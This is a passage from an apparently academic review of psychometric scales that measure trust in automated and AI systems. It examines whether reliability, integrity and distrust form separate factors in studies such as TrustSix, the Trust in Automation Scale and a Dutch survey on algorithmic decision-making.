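In *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) tested TrustSix, a 30-item questionnaire, on systems that make judgements of their own. It has five items for each of six dimensions: global trust, integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency. In the largest English-language sample, 883 people answered the items about fictional systems that detect skin cancer, identify poisonous mushrooms or drive a car. The researchers used a bifactor rotation, a form of factor analysis in which every item can load on one general factor and also on a more specific one. They found a general trust factor and five specific factors, including separate ones for integrity, perceived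 performance and unbiasedness.

The three systems seem well chosen for checking whether the same factors appear in different settings. They are less suited to testing integrity. A mushroom app can be dangerously wrong, but it has few chances to apply a principle its users would reject, whereas benefit software applies one every time it uses the appointment rule.

### Studies in which integrity has no factor of its own

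The strongest evidence against the distinction comes from the Chinese study. Its questionnaire initially had fourteen items, two of them about integrity. In an exploratory factor analysis of answers from 455 people, about half of the full sample of 934, the integrity items loaded on the same factor as the competence items, at .585 and .424. One competence item says that the tools' performance is "stable and consistent", so integrity merged with something close to perceived reliability in this analysis.

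The researchers dropped both integrity items, along with two benevolence items that had loaded on the same factor. The second integrity item was ambiguous because it loaded almost as highly on a factor for emotional and social qualities (.297). The first did not have this problem, and the researchers removed it partly because its content did not suit the factor. The final ten-item scale therefore contains no question about truthfulness, so a survey that uses it cannot show whether integrity matters to the public.

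One of the three remaining factors, transparency-grounded trust, measures what would raise trust in the system rather than a belief about it. A typical item is "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone who finds the tools very hard to understand can agree strongly, and so can someone who already trusts them and would like to trust them more. According to the study, people may answer such conditional statements differently from the others. In an analysis that included all three subscales, people who scored higher on this one used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

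All three transparency items begin with nearly the same words, which probably also makes them look more like a distinct quality than they are. The wording distorts the overall trust score, which is the mean of the three subscales. A user who gives the tools 2 out of 5 for capability and 2 for their social qualities, but strongly agrees that explanations would help, gets (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3, so her dissatisfaction with the explanations she receives has raised her trust score.

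Sun and colleagues found that integrity merged with benevolence rather than with reliability. They reduced 72 items about generative AI to 22 using responses from 1,546 people in China and the United States, then tested the shorter set on another 1,426. It had four factors: competence trust, which includes "The AI is reliable"; a joint factor called benevolence and integrity; affective trust; and perceived risk. The HTMT between competence trust and the joint factor was .633, so respondents did distinguish reliability from whatever the joint factor measures.

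However, most of the items in the joint factor describe a discreet and considerate friend and have little to do with principles. The five items cover whether the AI would keep a confidence, want to listen, refrain from criticising the user in front of others, take her worries seriously and avoid knowingly hurting her organisation. Items closer to honesty are in other factors. "The AI is deceptive" is part of perceived risk, and "I can trust the information presented to me by AI" is part of competence trust. A researcher who relied on the joint factor's name would conclude that integrity and reliability are well separated, even though respondents' answers grouped an item about truthful information with the item about reliability.

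*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, found no separate factors. They surveyed 752 people in the United Kingdom who used a language model almost daily or relied on it heavily. Each person rated the model they used most, from 0 to 10, on eight items: accuracy, privacy, fairness, safety, performance across topics, explanations, response to feedback and compliance with the law. In the half of the sample used for exploratory analysis, one factor accounted for 64% of the variance. Alpha for the whole sample was .90.

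The scale, PT-LLM-8, has only one item for each of these qualities, so separate factors for them could hardly have appeared. The fairness item, for example, had no other fairness item to form a factor with. Every statement also begins "I trust my primary LLM will", which may have encouraged respondents to answer from their overall trust in the model. One factor still did not account for everything. When Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the one-factor model on the other half of the sample, they allowed some items to correlate beyond what the factor explained.

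Put side by side, the studies show reliability items joining competence much more often than integrity.

| System rated | Reliability items grouped with | Integrity items grouped with |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No other belief | No other belief |
| Smart technologies in general | Competence | Benevolence |
| A newly described chatbot | Competence | Benevolence |
| Generative AI (China and United States) | Competence | Benevolence |
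| Generative AI tools (China) | Competence | Competence |
| Respondent's own main language model | All other items | All other items |

This pattern is evidence against treating reliability as the machine's version of integrity. Lee and See grouped reliability with ability, which seems closer to how respondents answer.

### Changing one quality at a time

A correlation between reliability and integrity ratings doesn't show how either rating would change if a system became less honest while working as well as before. An experiment can give better evidence by changing one quality and checking whether only the matching rating changes.

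Liu and colleagues told half of their participants that an American company had developed a chatbot model called DiscoveryAI, and gave the other half the same text about a Chinese company and a model called ZhengheAI. Human-like trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for the supposedly Chinese model, while functionality trust was practically the same for both. If participants had answered every item from a general good or bad impression, both scores should have differed between the groups. Participants evidently thought that a chatbot from a rival country could be just as capable but less honest or less well-meaning. We can't tell from the experiment which of those two qualities they doubted, because human-like trust combines them.

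Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, tried to separate all three of Mayer's qualities. Each of their 44 participants played an investment game with a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot. In every round the participant lent the partner between $1 and $13, and the partner promised a return, ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that were worth money, and sent some of the money back. In fact the researchers had recorded all of the partner's moves in advance. In the third and fourth rounds the partner broke the participant's trust in one of three ways:

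- Ability: the partner ran into buildings and searched areas that contained no boxes.
- Benevolence: the partner mostly collected red boxes, whose value it could not share with the participant.
- Integrity: the partner played well but sent back less than it had promised.

Participants got the same amount of money back in all three cases, so only the reason for the loss differed. After each round they rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability ratings fell furthest when the partner had played badly. Integrity ratings fell after all three kinds of violation, including bad play, with no significant difference between them. Zahedi's participants had similarly lowered all their scores for a robot that did its job badly.

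None of the ratings differed significantly between human and robot partners. Participants may have judged the robot's integrity more harshly than the person's after poor play, and the person's more harshly after a broken promise. That would fit the idea that people expect machines to work and other people to keep their word, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is too small to show that people can't tell these violations apart. Its 44 participants were split into six groups of about seven, and Alarcon and colleagues call the sample underpowered. The equal payments also make the integrity scores hard to interpret. A partner that promised a good return, crashed into buildings and sent back very little had also failed to deliver what it promised, so a participant who lowered its integrity score may have been thinking of the promise.

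### Why integrity merges with other beliefs

The evidence suggests that people have more than one opinion of a system. If they had only one, and the separate factors came from the way researchers write questionnaires, reliability and integrity should correlate at nearly 1 once researchers allow for errors in the answers. The correlations are lower: .51 for Facebook, about .65 between Sun's competence trust and joint factor, and about .82 between Choung's two factors. The effect of the Chinese label is also evidence against a single opinion.

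The same explanation is much more plausible for benevolence and integrity, which correlated at .966 in ratings of the chatbot. Most respondents seem to distinguish whether a system works from whether it means well, but not benevolence from integrity. They might if they had a reason to. The married couple in Singh and Mayer's mortgage example could see a bank's AI as kind to them and unfair to others, but someone who has read one paragraph about a chatbot knows of no such conflict. Facebook users had more information to judge from, and their ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at .69.

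A general impression of a system could make ratings of its reliability and integrity correlate strongly even if respondents still tell the two apart. An applicant who dislikes the benefit office may rate its software a little lower on everything and still give it more credit for consistency than for honesty. Wischnewski and colleagues' results for TrustSix help to judge the size of this effect. The general factor accounted for 75 to 80% of the variance in the total score (a hierarchical omega of .75 to .80), and all the factors together accounted for 97 to 98%. That leaves about a fifth of the variance for the specific qualities.

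The figure applies to the total of all 30 items, though, where the specific qualities partly cancel out. Suppose that all 30 items load at .60 on the general factor, and that the five items for each quality also load at .70 on a factor of their own. The general factor then accounts for 81% of the variance in the total score but only 41% of the variance in the five-item integrity score. So integrity scores can contain plenty of information of their own even when the general impression is strong. A researcher who reports only the total discards most of that information.

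Poor or scarce items can explain several of the mergers, especially in the Chinese study and PT-LLM-8. A factor analysis can barely identify a separate integrity factor from two items, and it can't identify one from a single item. Headings and wording can also create factors that reflect no real difference in belief, as may have happened with the Facebook headings and the conditional transparency items. Liu and colleagues found a small example within a single scale, where answers to two very similar benevolence items, about caring for people's well-being and being concerned about their problems, agreed more closely than the factor could explain. For a fair test, the city would need at least three differently worded items for each belief, in mixed order and with no headings.

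When everyone rates the same system, correlations can hide a distinction that every respondent makes, and better items would not solve this problem. For example, three applicants might rate the benefit software for reliability and integrity on a seven-point scale. A generous one gives it 7 and 4, a middling one 6 and 3, and a strict one 5 and 2. All three think the software is much more reliable than honest. But correlations measure how respondents differ from one another, and these three differ only in how generous they are. The correlation between the two ratings is therefore 1, and a factor analysis would find a single quality.

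Suppose that the same applicants also rate a second program, which breaks down constantly but follows rules they approve of. They rate its reliability and integrity 4 and 7, 3 and 6, and 2 and 5. The correlation within each program is still 1, but across all six pairs of ratings it is −.54. The applicants' opinions haven't changed, but the researcher can now see that they distinguish reliability from integrity, which a survey about either program alone would not have shown.

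Averages in real surveys suggest that respondents do tell reliability and integrity apart. In Yankouskaya's survey, users rated their models an average of 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling personal data securely, although both items belong to the same factor. In Choung's survey, smart technologies scored 3.64 out of 5 for functionality trust and 3.27 for human-like trust. These gaps are only suggestive, because wording alone can change how much people agree with a statement. It would be better to ask each person about several systems whose reliability and integrity vary independently, including one that works well under an unacceptable rule and one that works badly under a good rule. The three TrustSix vignettes vary the task, which is useful but doesn't create that contrast.

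The kind of technology probably matters too. Lankton and McKnight expected the six beliefs to be harder to separate for technologies with strongly human characteristics, and the chatbot studies partly support this. Honesty ratings are also especially likely to reflect mistakes when the system is a chatbot, because a chatbot mainly produces statements, and a false statement is both an error in performance and an untruth. This would explain why truthfulness merged with competence in China, and why Sun's respondents grouped trustworthy information with reliability. It also fits PT-LLM-8, where ratings of accuracy correlated more strongly with ratings of fairness (.67) than with ratings of performance across topics (.61).

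Benefit software can make a decision that is correct under the rules and honestly explained, but based on a rule that the applicant rejects. People who have received such a decision should find it easier to separate reliability from integrity than people who are rating a chatbot. None of these questionnaires went to people whose own cases the system had decided. Even among benefit applicants, the distinction may be clear only to those who have had a decision like the hospital patient's. Someone whose application went through without trouble has little reason to think about the software's principles, and would probably base their integrity rating on the fact that it worked.

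## The Trust in Automation Scale and the question of distrust

A fair test of whether people distinguish reliability from integrity needs several items on each. The Trust in Automation Scale, the most widely used questionnaire on trust in machines, has one item with the word "integrity" and one with the word "reliable", and both count towards the same score. Its items are instead divided into seven favourable statements about a system and five unfavourable ones. Researchers disagree about whether the unfavourable statements measure distrust as a separate attitude or whether people answer negative statements differently.

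### From words to statements

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the scale in a 2000 article. They objected that earlier questionnaires depended on their makers' theories of trust, and they wanted to start from how people use words. The technical report behind the article, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), describes three studies.

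In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. They also marked each of 138 words as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers dropped most of the words the students found irrelevant or disagreed about, added new ones from the students' descriptions, and ended up with 96. In the second study, 120 people rated how strongly each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems and some trust in general. In the third study, 30 people took the 30 words with the strongest links and rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky".

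Jian and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis, which joins the most similar words into groups, then the most similar groups into larger ones. They stopped when twelve groups remained for automated systems and wrote one statement for each.

| Group of words | Statement written for it |
|---|---|
| Lie, cheat, betray, deception, falsity, phony, misleading | The system is deceptive |
| Steal, sneaky | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
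| Distrust, mistrust, suspicion | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs |
| Beware | I am wary of the system |
| Harm, cruel | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| Confidence, assurance | I am confident in the system |
| Security | The system provides security |
| Integrity, honor | The system has integrity |
| Loyalty, fidelity | The system is dependable |
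| Reliability, trustworthy, honesty, promise, love, friendship | The system is reliable |
| Entrust | I can trust the system |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). They never see the words in the left-hand column. This matters most for "The system is reliable", which stands for a group of words that includes honesty, friendship and love. An applicant who gives the benefit software a 7 because it never crashes is not rating it on any of these.

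Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, who assess questionnaires against a checklist, gave the scale 6 of 13 points. They found no definition of trust, no figure for internal consistency, no test of validity and no account of how the words became statements. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication. They added that the groups of words behind the items seem to match the diagram for trust between people rather than the one for trust in machines. This may only be a mistake in the captions, because Jian's text describes the groups for machines much as the items have them, with "fidelity" next to "loyalty".

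Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and wrote that it still needed validation. None of their participants had rated an actual system. The instructions ask for the respondent's impression "while operating a machine", which suits a pilot or a plant operator. A benefit applicant doesn't operate the system, and she might take "provides security" to mean that the software protects her data or that it secures her housing.

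### One score for integrity and reliability

Suppose two applicants give the same answers to nine of the twelve statements and differ on the other three. One thinks the software works only moderately well but approves of its rules, so she gives it 4 for "dependable", 4 for "reliable" and 7 for "has integrity". The other, the hospital patient, gives it 7, 7 and 1. Both sets of answers add up to 15, so the two women have the same trust score. An office could not tell from that score whether to repair its program or change its appointment rule.

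Reporting the three items separately would help only a little, because each belief would then be measured by only one or two words. People also answer the three very similarly. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an automated agent to find targets in a simulated environment. Answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at .90, and answers to "has integrity" correlated with those two at .81 and .80.

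In the survey on AI by Scharowski and colleagues, "reliable" loaded .96 on the trust factor and "has integrity" loaded .75. Trust therefore accounted for 92% of the variance in the answers about reliability but only a little over half of the variance in those about integrity. The rest of the variance in the integrity answers could equally come from a distinct belief about the AI's principles or from uncertainty about what integrity means for a chatbot or a car, and a single item isn't enough to tell which.

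The familiarity item is the weakest, with a loading of .49. Some of Jian's first raters thought the word was unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. Someone the software has refused four times may be extremely familiar with it, and if she answers 7 on that item, her trust score rises. Wright and colleagues suggest rewording or dropping the item.

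### One dimension or two

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. They based this on their second study, in which some people rated how close each word was to trust and others rated how close it was to distrust. Across the words, the average trust and distrust ratings correlated at −.96 for trust in general and at −.95 for both trust between people and trust in automated systems.

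These are correlations between the meanings of words. They show that people don't associate trust-related words, such as "loyalty", with distrust, but not whether a person who trusts a system can also distrust it. Similarly, people would presumably rate "sugar" as close to "sweet" and far from "sour", even though a drink like lemonade can be both sweet and sour.

The procedure also made a strong correlation likely. Jian and colleagues had already removed most of the words that the first raters found irrelevant or ambiguous, so the remaining words mostly suggested either trust or distrust. Averaging over about twenty people per group evened out individual differences.

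When people rate an actual system, the trust and distrust items are less strongly opposed. Wright and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Spain, Bustamante and Bliss had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid. A model with two correlated factors, trust and distrust, fitted the students' answers best.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the same models on a much larger sample. Each of their 1,485 participants saw the accurate or inaccurate chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The bad car approached a pedestrian crossing without seeming to slow down for someone who wanted to cross. Participants completed one questionnaire for each system, with "AI" in place of "system" in the wording, for a total of 2,970.

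| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .887 | .157 | .085 |
| Two factors, trust and distrust | .952 | .103 | .051 |
| Usual requirement | at least .95 | at most .06 | at most .08 |

The one-factor model fails every fit criterion. The two-factor model fits much better, although its RMSEA is still too high. The very strong loadings of some trust items may exaggerate that misfit, but dividing the items into trust and distrust does not fully explain the answers.

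Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70 in this survey. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with Jian's −.95, although the −.70 compares people's ratings and the −.95 compares words. The −.70 also combines answers about good and bad systems. A bad system lowers trust and raises distrust, which pushes the correlation towards −1. The means and standard deviations for the four videos imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who had watched the same video. Many of them evidently gave distrust ratings that their trust ratings would not have predicted.

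Later studies also found two factors. In Wright's data, the factors correlated at .56 after the unfavourable items were reversed, or .69 when each person counted only once. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found two factors in the answers of 270 Americans to short stories about AI. The item "I am wary of the system" loaded on both. In a second sample of 270, the two-factor model fitted better with "wary" among the distrust items (CFI .96, RMSEA .09) than among the trust items (CFI .94, RMSEA .11). They compared only these two versions, so the second sample doesn't show how well a single factor would have fitted.

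They nevertheless consider the twelve-item total a suitable measure of trust, partly because its alpha is .94. But a scale that mixes unrelated qualities can also have a high alpha. In Scharowski's survey, alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items. Even if the two sets were uncorrelated, alpha for all twelve items would be about .84.

### How scoring changes the result

Some researchers reverse the five unfavourable answers and average all twelve, as Jian and colleagues intended. Others average the seven favourable and the five unfavourable answers separately. If T is the trust score and D the distrust score, the combined score is

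combined score = (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12

Someone who answers 6 to every statement gets (42 + 10) / 12 = 4.33, and someone who answers 2 to every statement gets (14 + 30) / 12 = 3.67. These combined scores are close together and near the middle of the scale, even though the two people's separate trust and distrust scores are far apart.

| Answers to the favourable items | Answers to the unfavourable items | Combined score | Trust score | Distrust score |
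|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.33 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6.00 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.00 | 2 | 6 |

Scharowski and colleagues interpret the first two patterns with a framework that the management scholar Roy Lewicki and his colleagues developed for trust between people. Low trust with low distrust suggests that someone has too little experience to judge, like a first-time chatbot user. High trust with high distrust suggests mixed experience, as when the same user later learns that the chatbot may write good poems but invent scientific references. A benefit applicant might be confident that the software calculates correctly but deeply suspicious of what the office uses it for.

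Both patterns could also come from how people fill in questionnaires. The respondent who answered 6 throughout may have agreed with everything, or ticked one column without reading. Wright and colleagues assumed something similar and discarded questionnaires with the same answer to all twelve items, or in which at least three of the first five answers matched at least four of the last seven. If some of these respondents sincerely felt both trust and distrust, the researchers removed the best evidence for two separate attitudes. The remaining questionnaires still produced two factors, so this kind of careless answering can't fully explain the split.

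The uneven numbers of items also affect the combined score. A respondent who agreed equally with every statement would score exactly 4 if six were favourable and six unfavourable, but with seven favourable and five unfavourable she scores above 4, so a general habit of agreeing looks like mild trust. This could contribute to the skew toward positive ratings that Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in the original scale in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

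The order of the statements is another possible source of bias, since all five unfavourable ones come first. A respondent who has just declined to call a system deceptive, underhanded or harmful may feel that she ought to praise it. Reading five unfavourable statements in a row could instead make her more suspicious. A researcher can find out which happens by giving the statements to different people in different orders. The direction of the bias matters for an office that publishes only one average, because the order alone could produce a score slightly above the midpoint.

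### A separate attitude or an effect of wording

According to Scharowski and colleagues, only about 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure and report distrust. Those who consider distrust a separate attitude from trust base this on its function. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that both make an uncertain world manageable, but in opposite ways. People who trust stop considering certain bad outcomes and take the risk, while people who distrust keep those outcomes in mind and take precautions. An applicant who merely lacks trust in the benefit software may do nothing, whereas one who distrusts it may photocopy every form and write down the name of each clerk she speaks to.

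Luhmann also associated distrust with stronger negative emotions, and Scharowski and colleagues tested this idea by asking participants how they had felt during each video. The trust and distrust scores did not correlate equally strongly and in opposite directions with each feeling, as they should if distrust were only the opposite of trust.

| | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | .41 | −.17 |
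| Negative feelings | −.32 | .46 |

The questionnaire on feelings also has separate positive and negative items. Someone who readily endorses negative words will score high on both distrust and negative feelings, and someone who readily endorses positive words will score high on both trust and positive feelings. An effect of wording alone would therefore produce much the same table, so the table is not good evidence that trust and distrust are two attitudes.

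The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence, because every distrust item in the scale is unfavourable to the system and every trust item is favourable. No factor analysis of these twelve items can separate their content from their wording. Wording can matter even for attentive respondents. "Underhanded" is a serious accusation, so a person who thinks a program is badly made may rate it 2 for reliability but be unwilling to rate it 6 for underhandedness.

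Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this alternative. They mention questionnaires on usability and website appearance in which positive and negative items also formed separate factors, which researchers attributed to the wording. They reply that those researchers had no theory to justify two qualities, while a long tradition of research distinguishes trust from distrust. That tradition is a reason to look for distrust as a separate attitude, but it doesn't show that these five items measure it. McGrath and colleagues also say they can't rule out an effect of the reversed items, or a broader trust factor behind both sets.

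A third possible explanation, that the distrust and trust factors really measure integrity and reliability, does not fit the answers in Wright's full set of questionnaires. Several distrust items do concern character ("deceptive", "underhanded", "suspicious of the system's intent"), and several trust items concern performance. But if the factors divided this way, "has integrity" should go with the reversed answers to "deceptive", since the two are near opposites in meaning. They correlate at only .37, compared with .80 for "has integrity" and "reliable". "Reliable" even correlates more strongly with the reversed "deceptive" item (.48) than "has integrity" does. The answers divide by whether a statement is favourable or unfavourable, with moral and technical items mixed on the favourable side.

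Wright and colleagues offer two further arguments for separate scores, both from an experiment in which 20 people classified possible threats with the agent's help. In all four parts of the experiment, trust was related to the number of errors participants thought the agent made, but distrust was significantly related to it in only one. The question was about errors, so an effect of negative wording alone should have tied it more closely to the distrust items, which counts in favour of a real difference. However, with 20 people a correlation has to be stronger than about .44 to be significant, so the other relationships with distrust may have been too weak for the experiment to detect.

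Wright and colleagues' other argument, that analysing trust and distrust separately adds insight, is less convincing. Mean trust was 4.50 when participants had to supply missing parts of the agent's reasoning themselves, compared with 5.16 when the agent supplied them. Mean distrust was 2.55, compared with 2.14. Trust fell as distrust rose, as one would expect if both measured a single dimension, and the combined score showed the drop more clearly than either separate score.

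*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compared Jian's Trust in Automation Scale with Chancey's questionnaire on performance, process and purpose. The data came from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments with an imperfect warning system. The analysis separated differences between students from changes in each student's answers between trials. The trust factor of Jian's scale predicted all three of Chancey's scores, with small to medium effects, but the distrust factor predicted none of them. This is why the two questionnaires were only weakly related overall. In one of the experiments, students who did three tasks at once scored higher on Jian's scale than those who did two, but the two groups' scores on Chancey's questionnaire hardly differed.

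The researchers conclude that distrust is probably a separate construct, only loosely related to trust. But Chancey's items are favourable statements about the system, which gave the favourable half of Jian's scale an advantage in predicting the answers. The comparison still shows that a study based on Lee and See's three bases of trust shouldn't use Jian's combined score to measure them.

Scharowski's survey gives some reason to doubt that these items measure a distinct, fearful attitude. Participants rated the bad car as far riskier than the bad chatbot (89 against 46 out of 100) and reported more negative feelings about it (2.25 against 1.58 on a five-point scale), but their distrust scores were almost the same (4.95 for the car and 4.81 for the chatbot). If distrust means expecting harm and preparing for it, a car that seems about to hit someone should provoke much more of it than a chatbot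 that makes arithmetic mistakes. The items may measure whether a system has behaved badly but not how serious the consequences could be.

To help settle the question, the city could add an unfavourable statement about performance, such as "The software often breaks down", and a favourable one about the absence of distrust, such as "I see no need to be on my guard with this software". If wording causes the split, the statement about breakdowns should group with "deceptive" and "underhanded". If distrust is a separate attitude, the statement about breakdowns should group with the reversed answers to "reliable", and the statement about being on one's guard should group with the distrust items even though it is worded favourably.

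Until someone runs such a test, Scharowski's advice to report two scores seems sensible, although the wording explanation gives a reason to keep the combined score as well. Reversed items are meant partly to cancel out a habit of agreeing. Separate averages leave the effect of that habit in both scores, which makes trust and distrust look more independent than they are. Publishing T and D loses no information, because anyone can calculate the combined score from them but can't recover them from the combined score alone.

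### Validation with AI systems and the short form

Jian and colleagues had hoped someone would test whether scores fall when a system gets worse. McGrath and colleagues did this for AI in two studies of 270 people each. Each person read one story, in a good or a bad version. The stories covered a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, and either a medical diagnosis app or a flight-booking app. In the first study, the bad systems performed poorly. The phone assistant, for example, had recommended a plan with bad reception and too little data. In the second study, the bad systems lacked integrity. The phone assistant had put companies that paid for placement at the top of its list without disclosing it.

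The combined score was much lower for the bad version of every system, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for performance and 1.5 to 2.5 for integrity. For the phone assistant, the mean was 3.38 after poor performance and 2.83 after hidden sponsorship, while both good versions scored a little over 5. The scale therefore responds to either kind of failure, but a low score doesn't show which one occurred. The two kinds of failure also overlap in the stories, because the sponsored list that misled the customer also left her with a needlessly expensive plan.

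McGrath and colleagues also asked how readily participants trusted other people and how readily they trusted machines. Among those who read about a good system, general readiness to trust machines correlated with higher scores in every case (.41 to .67). Readiness to trust people was mostly unrelated to the scores. Jian and colleagues had concluded from their word ratings that people have much the same concept of trust for humans and machines. Even if they do, someone who readily trusts other people may not readily trust software.

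Twelve questions are too many for a researcher who wants to measure trust every few minutes while people work with a system. McGrath and colleagues therefore produced a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale:

- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

They chose these items by how strongly each correlated with the rest of the scale, how much removing it lowered internal consistency and the average correlation between items, and how well it predicted the intention to use the system. They did not select the integrity item, and they take this as a sign that performance comes first when users decide whether to trust AI. The selection method makes that inference doubtful. Three of the four criteria favour items that resemble the others, and the full scale has only one item that names integrity. These criteria would tend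 to exclude an item with distinct content even if respondents cared about it a great deal.

The short form also has no unfavourable items, so it can't measure distrust or correct for respondents' habit of agreeing. Its alpha of .97 implies a mean correlation of about .92 between the three items, so they measure nearly the same thing. This may be acceptable when researchers measure trust repeatedly during a task and need speed more than detail.

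Two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, compared the short form with the full scale. All participants read about the phone assistant, and each answered only one version of the questionnaire.

| What the bad assistant did | Full scale: bad / good | Difference in standard deviations | Short form: bad / good | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed poorly | 3.45 / 5.05 | 1.6 | 2.66 / 5.22 | 2.1 |
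| Hid its sponsors | 3.19 / 4.79 | 1.8 | 2.92 / 5.30 | 1.9 |

When people learned of the hidden sponsors, scores on the short form fell about as much as scores on the full scale, although none of the short form's items mentions integrity. McGrath and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one for detecting that something has gone wrong. But because people lowered their ratings on a set of items that includes "reliable", a researcher who saw only the short-form scores could easily conclude that the assistant had technical faults rather than a dishonest ranking.

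Scores on both versions predicted whether participants said they would follow the assistant's recommendations. After McGrath and colleagues controlled for age, education, gender, readiness to trust people and machines, and which story the person had read, the short-form score explained another 23% of the variance in intentions in the performance study and 37% in the integrity study. The full scale added 27% and 19%.

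These relationships are very strong, but the two sets of questions are similar. A person who has rated an imaginary assistant as trustworthy is unlikely to say a minute later that she wouldn't follow its advice. McGrath and colleagues note that intentions are a limited guide to behaviour and call for studies of what people actually do.

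## What surveys about automated decisions ask and find

User studies ask people to rate a system they have used, but surveys about automated decisions go to the general public, and most respondents have never knowingly encountered the system. Researchers therefore give respondents a short description, called a scenario, and ask them to judge the system from that. For *Trust in algorithmic decision-making systems in health*, Martens, De Wolf and De Marez surveyed 1,082 people in Flanders about ADA Health, a chatbot that suggests diagnoses. Only 30 of them knew of it, so the others had to rely on a three-sentence description.

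### Judging from a scenario

A three-sentence description can't show whether a system behaves consistently from day to day, so respondents have to infer its reliability from other cues. Martens and colleagues told respondents that ADA bases its diagnoses on academic research, World Health Organization guidelines and the insights of doctors and specialists, but not how often the diagnoses are right. A respondent who respects doctors will probably rate ADA as accurate partly because of that respect.

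Two surveys that ask the same questions about automated decisions can get different results if only one mentions the algorithm's success rate or a chance to check its choices. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a study in which more than 1,000 participants chose between an algorithm and a human for decisions about online dating and shares. Participants who read that the algorithm was more likely to succeed were on average much more likely to choose it. In the shares scenario, people also accepted the algorithm more readily if they would see its choices before it invested the money.

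Integrity is even harder to judge, because a scenario seldom includes a principle that respondents could reject. The city might describe its benefit software as a program that checks income, rent and household size to decide who receives housing benefit. Most respondents would have no objection to that, and their integrity ratings would mainly reflect what they think of the city. If the description added that the program suspends payments to anyone who misses an appointment, even hospital patients, they would be rating that rule instead. A newspaper could report the average rating from either version as public trust in benefit software, even though the two averages measure different things.

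Everyone who rates a scenario has read the same words, so their ratings differ mostly because of what they already thought. The Flemish survey also covered IBM Watson Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments to hospital specialists. In separate questions that did not mention Watson, Martens and colleagues asked whether algorithms should be allowed to use people's health data for purposes such as training doctors, and whether decisions made by AI could be risky or lead to fear. The answers to these questions accounted for 62% of the variance in how accurate people thought Watson was, and 52% of the variance in how fair they thought it was. For ADA, the figures were 27% and 37%.

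A scenario rating can largely reflect a person's opinion of a whole class of technology. These opinions matter because people who will never operate a system may still be affected by its decisions. But scenario surveys are a poor test of whether people distinguish reliability from integrity, because both ratings may express the same general attitude.

### The Dutch survey

Aysolmaz, Müller and Meacham (2023), in *The public perceptions of algorithmic decision-making systems*, analysed the answers of 2,612 Dutch citizens from the LISS panel, whose members regularly answer questionnaires online. The sample is unusually good for this field because the researchers approached 3,241 randomly selected panel members and 84% responded. Each respondent read an introduction to one randomly chosen type of system. The survey covered five uses of algorithms, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's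 *Explain how the algorithm works so I can trust it!* (2023).

The team deposited the questionnaire in the panel's archive, where *Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* (Müller, Aysolmaz and Meacham, 2020) lists sixteen statements about the system. The archive entry doesn't assign the statements to scales, but they fall into eight pairs by wording. Each pair has one statement among the first eight and one among the last eight, which matches the questionnaire's two pages of eight items, so each pair is probably a scale.

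| Probable scale | Statement among the first eight | Statement among the last eight |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | I have heard or read about such systems | I am familiar with them |
| Transparency concern | I worry that it would be unclear how the system decides | An insufficient explanation would bother me |
| Fairness | The system would treat me fairly | It would be objective |
| Accountability | The organisation would act if I had a problem | It would compensate me for harm |
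| Privacy | I worry about the use of my personal information | My data would stay private |
| Trust | The system would provide high-quality decisions about me | It would not intentionally harm me |
| Usefulness | I am better off with its decisions | It would make my life more efficient |
| Intention to use | I would let the system help me | I would consider automated support |

(The statements are shortened here.)

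If this reading is right, the survey does not measure trust as confidence in reliability and integrity. "High-quality decisions" is closest to competence, and not intending harm is the least that benevolence requires. None of the sixteen statements is about consistency, dependability, honesty or keeping promises. Fairness, which Mayer and colleagues count as part of integrity, has its own scale and appears in the model as a cause of trust. Under Morgan and Hunt's definition, fairness would be part of trust, so the model would partly use trust to explain itself.

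The two trust statements also concern quite different beliefs, so averaging the responses would hide the difference. Someone may expect software to make excellent decisions and also believe that officials built it to catch people out.

Aysolmaz and colleagues' model has four steps:

1. A person is more or less concerned about transparency.
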